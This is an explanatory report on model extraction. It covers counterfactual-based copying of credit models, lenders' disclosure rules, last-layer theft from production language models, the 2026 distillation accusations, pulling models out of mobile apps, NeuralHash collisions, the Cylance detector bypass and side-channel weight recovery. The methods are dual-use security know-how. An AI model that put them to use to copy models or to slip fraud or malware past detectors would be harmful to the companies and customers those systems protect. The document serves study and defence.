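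If the boundary consists of flat pieces, the attacker needs at least one counterfactual for each piece. Flat pieces can't match a smooth curve exactly, so the attacker uses more and more of them to approximate it. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) uses the geometry of such shapes to relate the number of counterfactuals to the copy's error. For a smooth convex boundary with d inputs, the error from n flat pieces shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d − 1)). With two inputs, doubling the number of pieces cuts the error to a quarter. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 23 times as many pieces.

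An attacker rarely needs the whole boundary, though, and surrogates trained on counterfactuals have closely matched their targets with far fewer queries than this suggests. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) attacked small neural networks trained on three public data sets. One data set covered about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, and the model trained on it predicted who would default. Each query returned a decision and a counterfactual, and the attacker trained a surrogate on both. With 1,000 queries, the surrogate matched the credit model on about 98% of test records and the other two models on 92% to 95%. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference.

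Knowing what real records look like mattered more. On data about people's incomes, an attacker still reached about 93% fidelity knowing only how common each value of each attribute was. Fidelity fell to between 84% and 86% when the attacker drew inputs at random from the whole input space.

The study's comparison with ordinary extraction probably overstates the benefit of counterfactuals. Without them, 4,948 queries produced a copy of the credit model with only 88.5% fidelity. That copy's accuracy was 77.9%, almost exactly the share of people in the data who did not default, which suggests that it predicted repayment for nearly everyone. A better-trained copy might have come much closer to the target without any explanations.

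Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found a flaw in training on applications and their counterfactuals together. In the lender example, a copy trained on the refused point (0.5, 0.3) and the approved point (0.194, 0.758) tends to put the boundary halfway between them. At that midpoint, the lender's p is about 0.40, twice its limit. They instead submit the counterfactual as a new query, request its counterfactual, and train on the two counterfactuals, which lie close to the boundary on opposite sides.

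For a linear model, one such pair gives an exact copy, but Wang and colleagues had no equivalent proof for nonlinear models. They tested the method on neural networks, two of them trained on credit data. It did better than earlier methods when queries were few, but its advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. The method requires the service to tell approved applicants what would get them refused, which they acknowledge is uncommon.

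Tree models can be recovered exactly because their decision boundaries run parallel to the axes. Khouna and colleagues first request the counterfactual nearest to the centre of the input space. The inputs that change show where the model has a split. The attack divides the space there and repeats the request in each part. It stops dividing a part when no counterfactual exists there, because everyone in that part gets the same decision.

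On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the attack needed an average of 74 queries to copy random forests of five trees and 130 queries to copy forests of 100 trees. The surrogate methods did not always produce a perfect copy, even with 3,000 queries. Many of the trees were redundant, and the data had only five inputs, three of them yes/no. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so with ten splits on each of ten inputs, the attack could need on the order of ten billion queries.

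The researchers did not test boosted trees, although their theory covers them. The attack also needs a service that finds the true nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker names, which an ordinary lender has no reason to offer. Giving less precise counterfactuals would prevent exact recovery of the model, but an attacker might still be able to train a surrogate. In most of their tests, surrogates trained on approximate counterfactuals did better than those trained on exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

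### What lenders have to disclose

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But according to the official commentary, it need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and it doesn't have to give any weights, thresholds or counterfactuals. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit bureau's score must also disclose the score and its key factors, which exposes the bureau's model more than the lender's.

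Reasons can still reveal something about the weights if the lender lists them in order of importance. The commentary allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Suppose the invented lender does this, again with an average applicant at (0.3, 1.0). For applicants with a debt input of 0.6, income is listed first when the income input is below 0.8, and debt is listed first above that. With a debt input of 0.9, the order changes at an income input of 0.6. An extra 0.3 of debt therefore counts as much as 0.2 less income, so the debt and income weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. Finding these two points would take many refused applications, and the attacker still wouldn't know the cut-off.

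The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bureau whose scores are used this way must therefore give people an explanation too.

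The court set out what such an explanation requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not meet this standard, because most people couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

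That is close to a counterfactual. The ruling doesn't entitle applicants to a lender's parameters, but such a precise answer could reveal the whole boundary of a linear model. The court did not ask for the nearest change or exact figures, so a lender can probably comply while revealing less, for example by describing the effect of one input at a time in round numbers.

A company cannot refuse access just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that generally deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

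### The dispute over secret formulas

Milli and colleagues give three reasons why a company might keep a model secret: rivals could copy it, it might leak information about its training data, and people who know how it works could game it. The risk of gaming is greatest when applicants supply the inputs themselves. For example, an applicant who knows the hypothetical lender's formula can calculate how much income to falsely report to be approved.

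Supporters of open scoring answer that a score can safely be public if it uses only verified facts, because people then have to change the facts to change the score. This works well against false statements but less well for inputs that are merely correlated with repayment. If a lender rewards people for having an old credit card, someone can keep an unused card open without becoming more likely to repay.

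SCHUFA kept its formula secret for many years, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that it did not have to reveal its weights. In 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany launched OpenSCHUFA and asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate them, which a few thousand did. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the records and found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them. The donors were volunteers, so the data couldn't show how common this was.

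OpenSCHUFA did not reconstruct SCHUFA's formula, even though SCHUFA had said it used logistic regression, which is easy to copy under laboratory conditions. The project couldn't choose its inputs, and the records did not show how SCHUFA turned a person's history into features. SCHUFA also used several scores for different industries. This suggests that pooling people's records is a much weaker way to copy a model than sending chosen queries, though it was enough to find questionable results.

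SCHUFA published a new score in March 2026. It uses 12 criteria, down from about 100 in the old system (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the maximum points for each criterion, which add up to 999, the highest possible score. People can see the points for their own data and check the sum, so nobody needs an extraction attack to learn how this score works. The table groups the criteria by what someone would have to do to gain points.

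| Criteria | Maximum points | How to gain them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | Pay on time; a settled default can count for up to three years |
| Age of oldest bank contract, oldest credit card and current address | 244 | Wait, for up to 20 years |
| Recent enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards; other recent enquiries | 216 | Apply for little or nothing for a year |
| Instalment loans: number taken in the past year, longest remaining term, repayment status | 146 | Borrow less and repay |
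| Mortgage | 55 | Take one out |
| Identity check | 38 | Complete one |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Have none, or wait two years |

Applicants can't get most of these points just by claiming them, because SCHUFA relies on its own records. But they can gain some easily without becoming a better risk. Enquiries and the identity check together are worth up to 254 points, while only 135 points separate the top of the "sufficient" class from the bottom of the "excellent" one. *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet*, an article on the finance site finanzen.net, advises people to make their applications close together, because the score counts several enquiries within 28 days as one. Verified facts also give little protection against fraudsters who use stolen identities and can now work out which kinds would score well.

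The same article reports that the new score put 83% of people in the same class as the old score for banks. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a simple public formula can replace a secret one, because 62% of people are in the top class under the new score. If the old classes had similar shares, chance alone would produce about 44% agreement. The 83% figure also doesn't show which score predicts defaults better.

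SCHUFA has not made all of its scoring public. Hesse reports that journalists at the broadcaster NDR and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA still offers other models, including a separate mortgage score. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less open than it claims. Lenders also add their own rules and data, such as income, so someone who knows the public formula can't be sure of a lender's decision.

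Use of the new score is also limited so far. *Neuer Schufa Score*, an article on the welfare advice site Gegen Hartz, reported soon after the launch that only about a quarter of the firms that had used the industry scores were receiving the new one, and that the rest had until the end of 2028 to switch. Hartmann (2026) reported in *Schufa* that the Federal Court of Justice was hearing another case about SCHUFA's scoring in October 2026. It is too early to tell whether people who adjust their behaviour to the published formula default more often than their scores predict.

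## Copying large language models through their answers

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers in text instead of giving a score or a decision. "Copying" one can mean recovering some of its parameters, which researchers have managed for a single layer, or training another model to do the same tasks, which reveals none of the original's parameters. The accusations that American AI companies made in 2026 are about the second kind, in which a rival trains on a model's answers, and they include little detail about how close the resulting copies are.

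### Recovering the last layer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden vector. LLaMA 65B, a Meta model that researchers can download, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers.

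The attacks that recover small networks from their kinks don't work on large language models, partly because they rely on changing the input by tiny amounts, and a prompt can only change by whole tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the model's output instead and recovered the last layer.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two. An attacker sends three prompts, which the model turns into the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the model's scores for the five tokens, with one column of scores per prompt.

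| Token | Weights (secret) | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Scores, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| loan | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| rate | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| stop | −1, 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |

Each score is the sum of the token's two weights, each multiplied by the matching hidden number. For "rate" on the second prompt, that is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The third column is the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two columns, because all five scores come from only two hidden numbers. The rank of the table is the number of columns that aren't combinations of earlier ones, and here it equals the hidden width. The attacker can therefore find the width by sending prompts until every new column is a combination of earlier ones. With a real model, rounding makes these combinations inexact, so the attacker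 uses a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition. It gives a list of values, and the number of values before a sharp drop is the width.

The attacker can also partly recover the weights from the columns. In every column, the score for "loan" is the sum of those for "yes" and "no", "rate" is twice "yes" minus "no", and "stop" is twice "no" minus "yes". If "yes" scores 4 and "no" scores 1 on a new prompt, the attacker knows that "loan", "rate" and "stop" score 5, 7 and −2. But the attacker can't determine the exact weights. As with ReLU neurons, the hidden numbers can be rescaled, or mixed in any reversible way, without changing any output if the weights change to match.

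More importantly, the attacker doesn't learn the parameters that turn a prompt into a hidden vector, which make up nearly all of the model. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total.

Commercial services didn't return whole columns of scores, but some gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. An attacker could use the bias to lift four unlikely tokens into the top five alongside a reference token, and so work out four new scores per query. For a model with a width of 1,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000, recovering the whole layer would take about 12.5 million queries. Finding only the width would take about 250,000, because the attacker needs scores for just over 1,000 tokens.

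With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

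OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The researchers recovered the last layers of ada and babbage almost exactly, apart from the unavoidable mixing, but did not extract the other three, to keep their weights secure. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Stopping users from combining biases with probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model picks that token.

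Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer below. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, offers an explanation: many different versions of that layer produce exactly the same scores. In a toy model with a width of 64, the outputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of the layer undetermined. That share follows from the toy's design, in which inputs used only 8 of the 64 available directions. A real model may use far more of its width, and Khilar leaves open whether the result holds for real models. Khilar also found that random noise as large as the scores didn't hide the toy model's width, though it made the recovered weights less exact.

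### Training on collected answers

To distil a language model, the copier collects its answers to many prompts and trains another model to produce the same text. Suppose the original continues "The lender will probably" with "refuse", and the new model gives that token a probability of 0.10. Training measures the error as −ln(0.10), or about 2.3, and adjusts the new model's parameters slightly to reduce it. When the probability reaches 0.60, the error is about 0.5. Repeating this process over millions of tokens makes the new model answer more like the original on similar prompts.

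The copier usually starts with a capable model and adds skills to it. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* (November 2026).

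Copiers can also have the original model grade the new model's attempts, then train the new model on those grades. They also want the reasoning that a model works through before it answers, because it shows the new model how to reach an answer. Instead of sending prompts themselves, copiers can buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks.

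### The accusations of 2026

Google reported that one campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which cites NBC News. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of copying Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. To identify the labs, Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's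 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is correct, the switch is good evidence that MiniMax was trying to copy Claude, but it doesn't show how much MiniMax gained.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In their joint advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies urge AI companies to look for such campaigns, subtly alter the answers that suspects receive, and share intelligence.

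The advisory comes from three agencies, but some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period, so neither the original R1, released in early 2025, nor a later version from the same period could have learned from it. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI had published. These problems don't refute the broader accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists of models.

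On 10 September, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it had reported for three labs in February. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies.

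OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. It said the campaign's operators wanted its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, but had not broken its encryption or got into a database. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence of the link, and it wasn't sure that all the activity was related.

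OpenAI also didn't say how often the attempts succeeded or which models the operators were after, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The same article gives Anthropic's figures for the conversations Moonshot passed on over ten days. The table compares how heavily each campaign used its accounts.

| Campaign | Prompts or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
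|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs against Claude, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Alibaba against Claude, at its peak | almost 3 million a day | 3,500 | 860 a day |
| Moonshot against Claude, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 a day |

An account that sends two prompts a day looks like any other customer's, so a provider has to detect a copying campaign spread across such accounts by what the prompts have in common. Average activity per account can also mislead. In one case Anthropic described in February, a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

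In October, The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to establish this. Anthropic estimated, on early evidence, that new safeguards had cut the amount of data copiers collected from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The reported use of GPT-6 Astra suggests that some copiers may just have switched from Claude to OpenAI's models.

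For an investigation published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents in which researchers and firms openly describe training on American models' answers. These documents leave little doubt that the practice is common. They don't show that the covert campaigns took place, since using a few thousand answers for a published paper is very different from conducting 151 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts.

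### Denials and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman thought in July that it was too soon to know whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models this way.

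The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and the accusers agree. Anthropic says AI labs routinely use it on their own models. The dispute is over permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to build competing models, and Anthropic's have a similar rule. Breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily illegal. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

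Critics also point out that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. The Decoder mocks Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft. This is a fair objection to the companies' moral claims, and it may matter to how far the law should protect a model's answers, but it is irrelevant to whether the copying happened.

It is less clear how much the copying achieved. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' AI development and cite the scale of the campaigns as evidence. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the collected answers improved the models. The best evidence would be a comparison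 of the same model trained with and without those answers, which only the developers could make.

### What such a copy is worth to an attacker

A fraudster needs a high-fidelity copy, but the published figures cover only the number of prompts and accounts, not how closely the copies match the original. According to Anthropic, the February campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, so the copies are probably closest to Claude on those tasks. A fraudster couldn't use them to learn how a bank's assistant judges a suspicious payment.

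Someone with a distilled copy has white-box access only to that copy. They can compute its gradients, but the original has different parameters and perhaps a different architecture, so an input designed using the copy may not work on the original. Anthropic thinks a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, the copy's acceptance of a harmful request is weak evidence that the original would accept it too.

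An attacker who has stolen only the last layer still can't calculate how a change to the prompt affects the scores, because that requires all the layers in between. Carlini and colleagues thought the stolen layer might improve other attacks but didn't test this, and they saw no immediate practical consequences.

### A bank that builds on a public model

A bank that builds on a model anyone can download can be much more exposed to copying than the company behind Claude or ChatGPT. Suppose the bank takes a public language model, leaves its layers unchanged and trains only a new last layer that scores messages as likely scams. An attacker can download the same public model, run any message through it and read the hidden vector that the new layer would receive. Only the new layer's weights are unknown, and the attacker can solve for them as in the invented lender's logistic model, with the numbers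 in the hidden vector in place of debt and income. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted the private last layer of such a model in 2021.

With a hidden width of 768, the new layer has 769 parameters, so about 769 messages with exact scores would be enough. If the filter returned only "scam" or "not scam", the attacker would need roughly 15,000 messages, based on the rate of about 20 queries per parameter in the 2016 experiments. This is a rough estimate, because those models were smaller and the attacker could choose their inputs freely, whereas text can't produce every possible hidden vector. In either case, the attacker would have white-box or nearly white-box access to the whole filter, since all its other parameters are public.

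If the bank retrains every layer, the hidden vectors change and the equations no longer hold exactly. An attacker could instead download the public model and train it on the bank's answers. Because the bank's model started from the same parameters, the result would probably be a closer copy than an unrelated model trained the same way. The attacker could also test inputs on the public model without training it.

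All of this requires the attacker to know which public model the bank used. A supplier's documentation or a job advertisement might reveal it. If the bank's assistant returns token scores, the attacker can also use them to work out the model's hidden width. This narrows the choice but doesn't always identify the model, since LLaMA 7B and Pythia-6.9B both have a width of 4,096. An attacker who recovered the whole last layer could compare it with those of public models, which would probably identify the model if the bank had left that layer unchanged. Banks rarely have a reason to show customers token scores, so an attacker who can see them is more likely to be a business partner or an insider.

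When a bank rents a commercial model and adds its own instructions, a fraudster doesn't need a distilled copy to study the model, because they can usually rent the original too. A copy would still let them compute gradients and test inputs without the provider seeing the inputs or closing their account. But neither the original nor the copy includes the bank's instructions, the customer data it supplies or the checks it runs on the answers. The fraudster would have to infer the effects of these by querying the bank's own system.

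## Reverse engineering models installed in apps, products and chips

Banks usually run their credit and fraud models on servers, but a banking app may contain other models, such as one that checks a customer's face or reads an identity card. Anyone who installs the app gets a copy of those models and can study them on their own phone for as long as they like, without querying the bank. The same is true of a malware detector on an office computer and of a model inside a camera's chip, though reading the chip takes more equipment.

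### From an installed file to a working copy

An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can unpack. Most of the models inside are files in published formats, stored in one of two standard folders, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). These files normally contain both the architecture and the parameters, because the software that runs the model needs them. Someone who finds an unprotected file immediately has white-box access.

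Developers can encrypt the model file, but the app has to decrypt it to run the model, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are generally too slow for a phone app. An attacker can run the app on a phone they control, watch its memory with a standard analysis tool, and copy the model once the app has decrypted it. Encryption therefore only stops people who unpack apps without running them, including anyone who collects models from thousands of apps automatically.

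*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists 15 apps whose encrypted models the researchers extracted this way. For 12 of them, the researchers could wait until the app released the memory holding the model, because the app hadn't erased the model first. One loan app encrypted its models individually, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the researchers still found decrypted models in its memory.

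Some developers convert the model into program code, leaving no model file to find. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, describe a tool that rebuilds a trainable model from such code, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) has the same aim. Other developers send the model to the phone only when the app needs it, but this only delays an attacker, since the model still ends up on the phone. Sun's team found 109 apps that contained machine learning software but no model, and these presumably download one. Protecting one version of an app may not be enough either. Huang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers designed attacks on iPhone apps by using the Android versions as stand-ins.

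Unknown preprocessing is less of an obstacle with an installed model than with a stolen parameter file, because the app contains the code that prepares the inputs. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) extracted 177 unprotected models. They could test only 21 without adapting anything. For the other 156, their tool traced the app's code to find what went into the model and what its outputs meant. Of the inputs it identified, 97% were correct, as were 91% of the outputs. Finding and extracting the models took a little over a minute per app, and identifying the inputs and outputs took less than six more minutes.

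Hiding a model's inputs doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. One malware-detection app left its model unencrypted but encrypted the description of its more than 1,000 input features. Sun and colleagues recovered the description by intercepting the app's decryption step.

### How many apps protect their models

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, examined the most popular free apps on Google Play in September 2018. They checked 120 models for protection and found 23 encrypted. Another 24 were only obfuscated, meaning the developer had removed layer names and other readable text, which makes a model harder to understand but no harder to copy. Two later surveys covered more apps.

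| Survey | Apps examined | Apps containing models | Share without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 | 211 | 61% of 120 models were neither encrypted nor obfuscated |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 1,468 | 41% of apps and 65% of models were unencrypted |
| Deng and colleagues | 62,583 | 568 | 72% of 245 distinct models loaded without any unlocking |

The 65% is calculated from the counts Sun's team gives, 4,254 of 6,522 models, although the paper prints 77%. The shares don't show a trend, because the surveys define protection differently and cover different app stores. Sun's team included two Chinese app stores, where about two thirds of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 26% on Google Play.

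How often encryption fails in practice is less certain. Sun's team tried to extract encrypted models from 82 apps and succeeded with 18. In 53 of the others, they could not start the function that used the model, often because a loan or banking app required a local phone number or bank account. They succeeded with 62% of the 29 apps where they did start it (the paper says 66%). A fraudster with a local bank account would face fewer of these obstacles, and the researchers deliberately used only simple methods.

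Later evidence is more mixed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Taking models from the app packages worked for 49% of all models and 34% of unique ones. Methods that copy models from memory worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. Unencrypted models are therefore easy to steal from apps, but encrypted ones may take considerable work for each app.

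### Face checks, identity cards and bank cards

Models in finance apps mostly check customers' identities. Of the 960 models Deng's team found, 55 were in finance apps, mainly for face recognition. Sun's team found software for liveness detection, which checks that a living person, rather than a photograph, is in front of the camera, in 872 apps. They also found software for reading identity cards in 483 apps and bank cards in 299. They identified these functions from the software libraries in each app, so some apps may never use them. More than 100 of the apps offered banking or loans.

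The same few suppliers sell these models to many companies. One liveness model from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, appeared in 81 apps, so even if a bank protects its own app carefully, an attacker can copy the model from another company's app. The bank might not learn of the theft, since nothing happens on its systems.

A copy of a card-reading model is probably of little use to a fraudster, because it only turns a picture of a card into digits. Its value is mainly commercial. Sun's team reports that Face++, another supplier, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence to use its software offline. A copy of a liveness model is more dangerous, because a fraudster can use it to test forged faces in private before opening an account in someone else's name. Even so, passing the check on the phone may not be enough. Deng's team found an app that extracted facial features on the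 phone but sent them to a server for recognition.

Sun's team contacted 12 companies whose apps had leaked models, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and SenseTime, and five replied. One hadn't known that its models could leak, and another hadn't realised what a leak could do. Two had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those companies was waiting for better hardware support. The fifth had encrypted its models and said it would work on stronger protection.

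### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a string of 96 bits, designed to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the picture. The phone would compare this string, in encrypted form, with those of the known images.

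Less than two weeks later, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar announced that the network was already in iOS 14.3, released the previous year, and published instructions for converting it to a format that runs on an ordinary computer. The copy's output could differ from an iPhone's by a few bits because of small differences in arithmetic, but it was close enough to learn from. The developer reported that NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation.

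Within hours, Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel Labs, used the copy to produce a patch of grey noise with the same 96 bits as a photograph of a dog. Someone could in principle have used the same method to make harmless pictures that the system would flag, or to alter an illegal picture so that it no longer matched. To get a harmless picture flagged, they would also have needed the bits of an image on Apple's list, and Apple had encrypted those bits on the phone.

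Apple replied that the published network was a generic version, not the one it planned to use, and that it had intended researchers to be able to inspect the algorithm. An account would need about 30 matches, and a second, different hash on Apple's servers would check those matches before anyone at Apple looked at the account. That second check was probably the stronger part of the reply, because nobody could extract it from a phone. Apple never deployed the system, so no one tested the full system against real attacks. Apple delayed it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, after much wider criticism about privacy and surveillance.

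Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) later examined a similar feature on Android. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, they extracted the model that a system service uses to recognise sensitive images and showed how to get such images past it. They work for Skyld AI, which sells protection for installed models, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but this does not make their demonstration less valid.

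### Cylance's malware detector

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reported that they had reverse engineered a program sold by Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought earlier that year. The program used machine learning to decide whether a file was malicious before it could run, and the researchers studied it on their own machine. They found that the model scored each file, but that a second mechanism could override the score and favoured files resembling certain trusted programs, one of which was a popular video game.

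They then added harmless material from the game to malicious files, without changing what the files did. They reported that the altered versions of all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 got past the detector, as did close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The researchers found the weakness by reading how the product made its decision, without calculating gradients or training a surrogate. The technique worked on files they hadn't studied individually.

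BlackBerry Cylance confirmed the problem but disputed that the bypass was universal. It said the technique affected one of the product's anti-malware components and worked only in certain circumstances. The company corrected the scoring on its own servers first, then sent customers an updated program over the following days. It also said it had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

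An attacker could also read the code of a fraud or security product that a bank installs on customers' devices and find any exceptions it contains, such as a rule that trusts payments to well-known shops. An exception may be more useful to the attacker than the model's parameters.

### Reading a model from a chip's signals

If a chip keeps the model where no software can read it, an attacker may still learn about the model by measuring the chip as it runs. The chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions, running time and memory traffic all depend on the calculation, and are called side channels when they reveal secrets.

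The architecture is usually easier to recover than the parameters. Each layer produces its own pattern in a recording, and a larger layer usually takes longer. An attacker can recover weights because many chips use slightly more power when they handle a number with more ones in its binary form. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the weight is 5, the results are 5, 15, 25 and 35, which contain 2, 4, 3 and 3 ones. If the weight is 3, the results contain 2, 2, 4 and 3. An attacker who measures a pattern of low, high, medium, medium can rule out 3. They can't rule out 10, because doubling a number doesn't change how many ones it has in binary, so they need other measurements to find the scale. Real signals are noisy, so the attacker has to average many recordings.

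In *CSI NN* (2019), Lejla Batina and colleagues used an electromagnetic probe and an oscilloscope to copy neural networks running on two simple microcontrollers. They sent known inputs and recovered the layers, the number of neurons, the activation functions and the weights. For a network that read handwritten digits, the copy was 98.15% accurate and the original 98.16%. For one that classified small photographs, the copy was 78.11% accurate and the original 78.47%. These figures measure accuracy rather than how often the copy and the original agreed, but the average weight error on the first network was around 0.0025, so that copy probably made nearly the same mistakes as the original.

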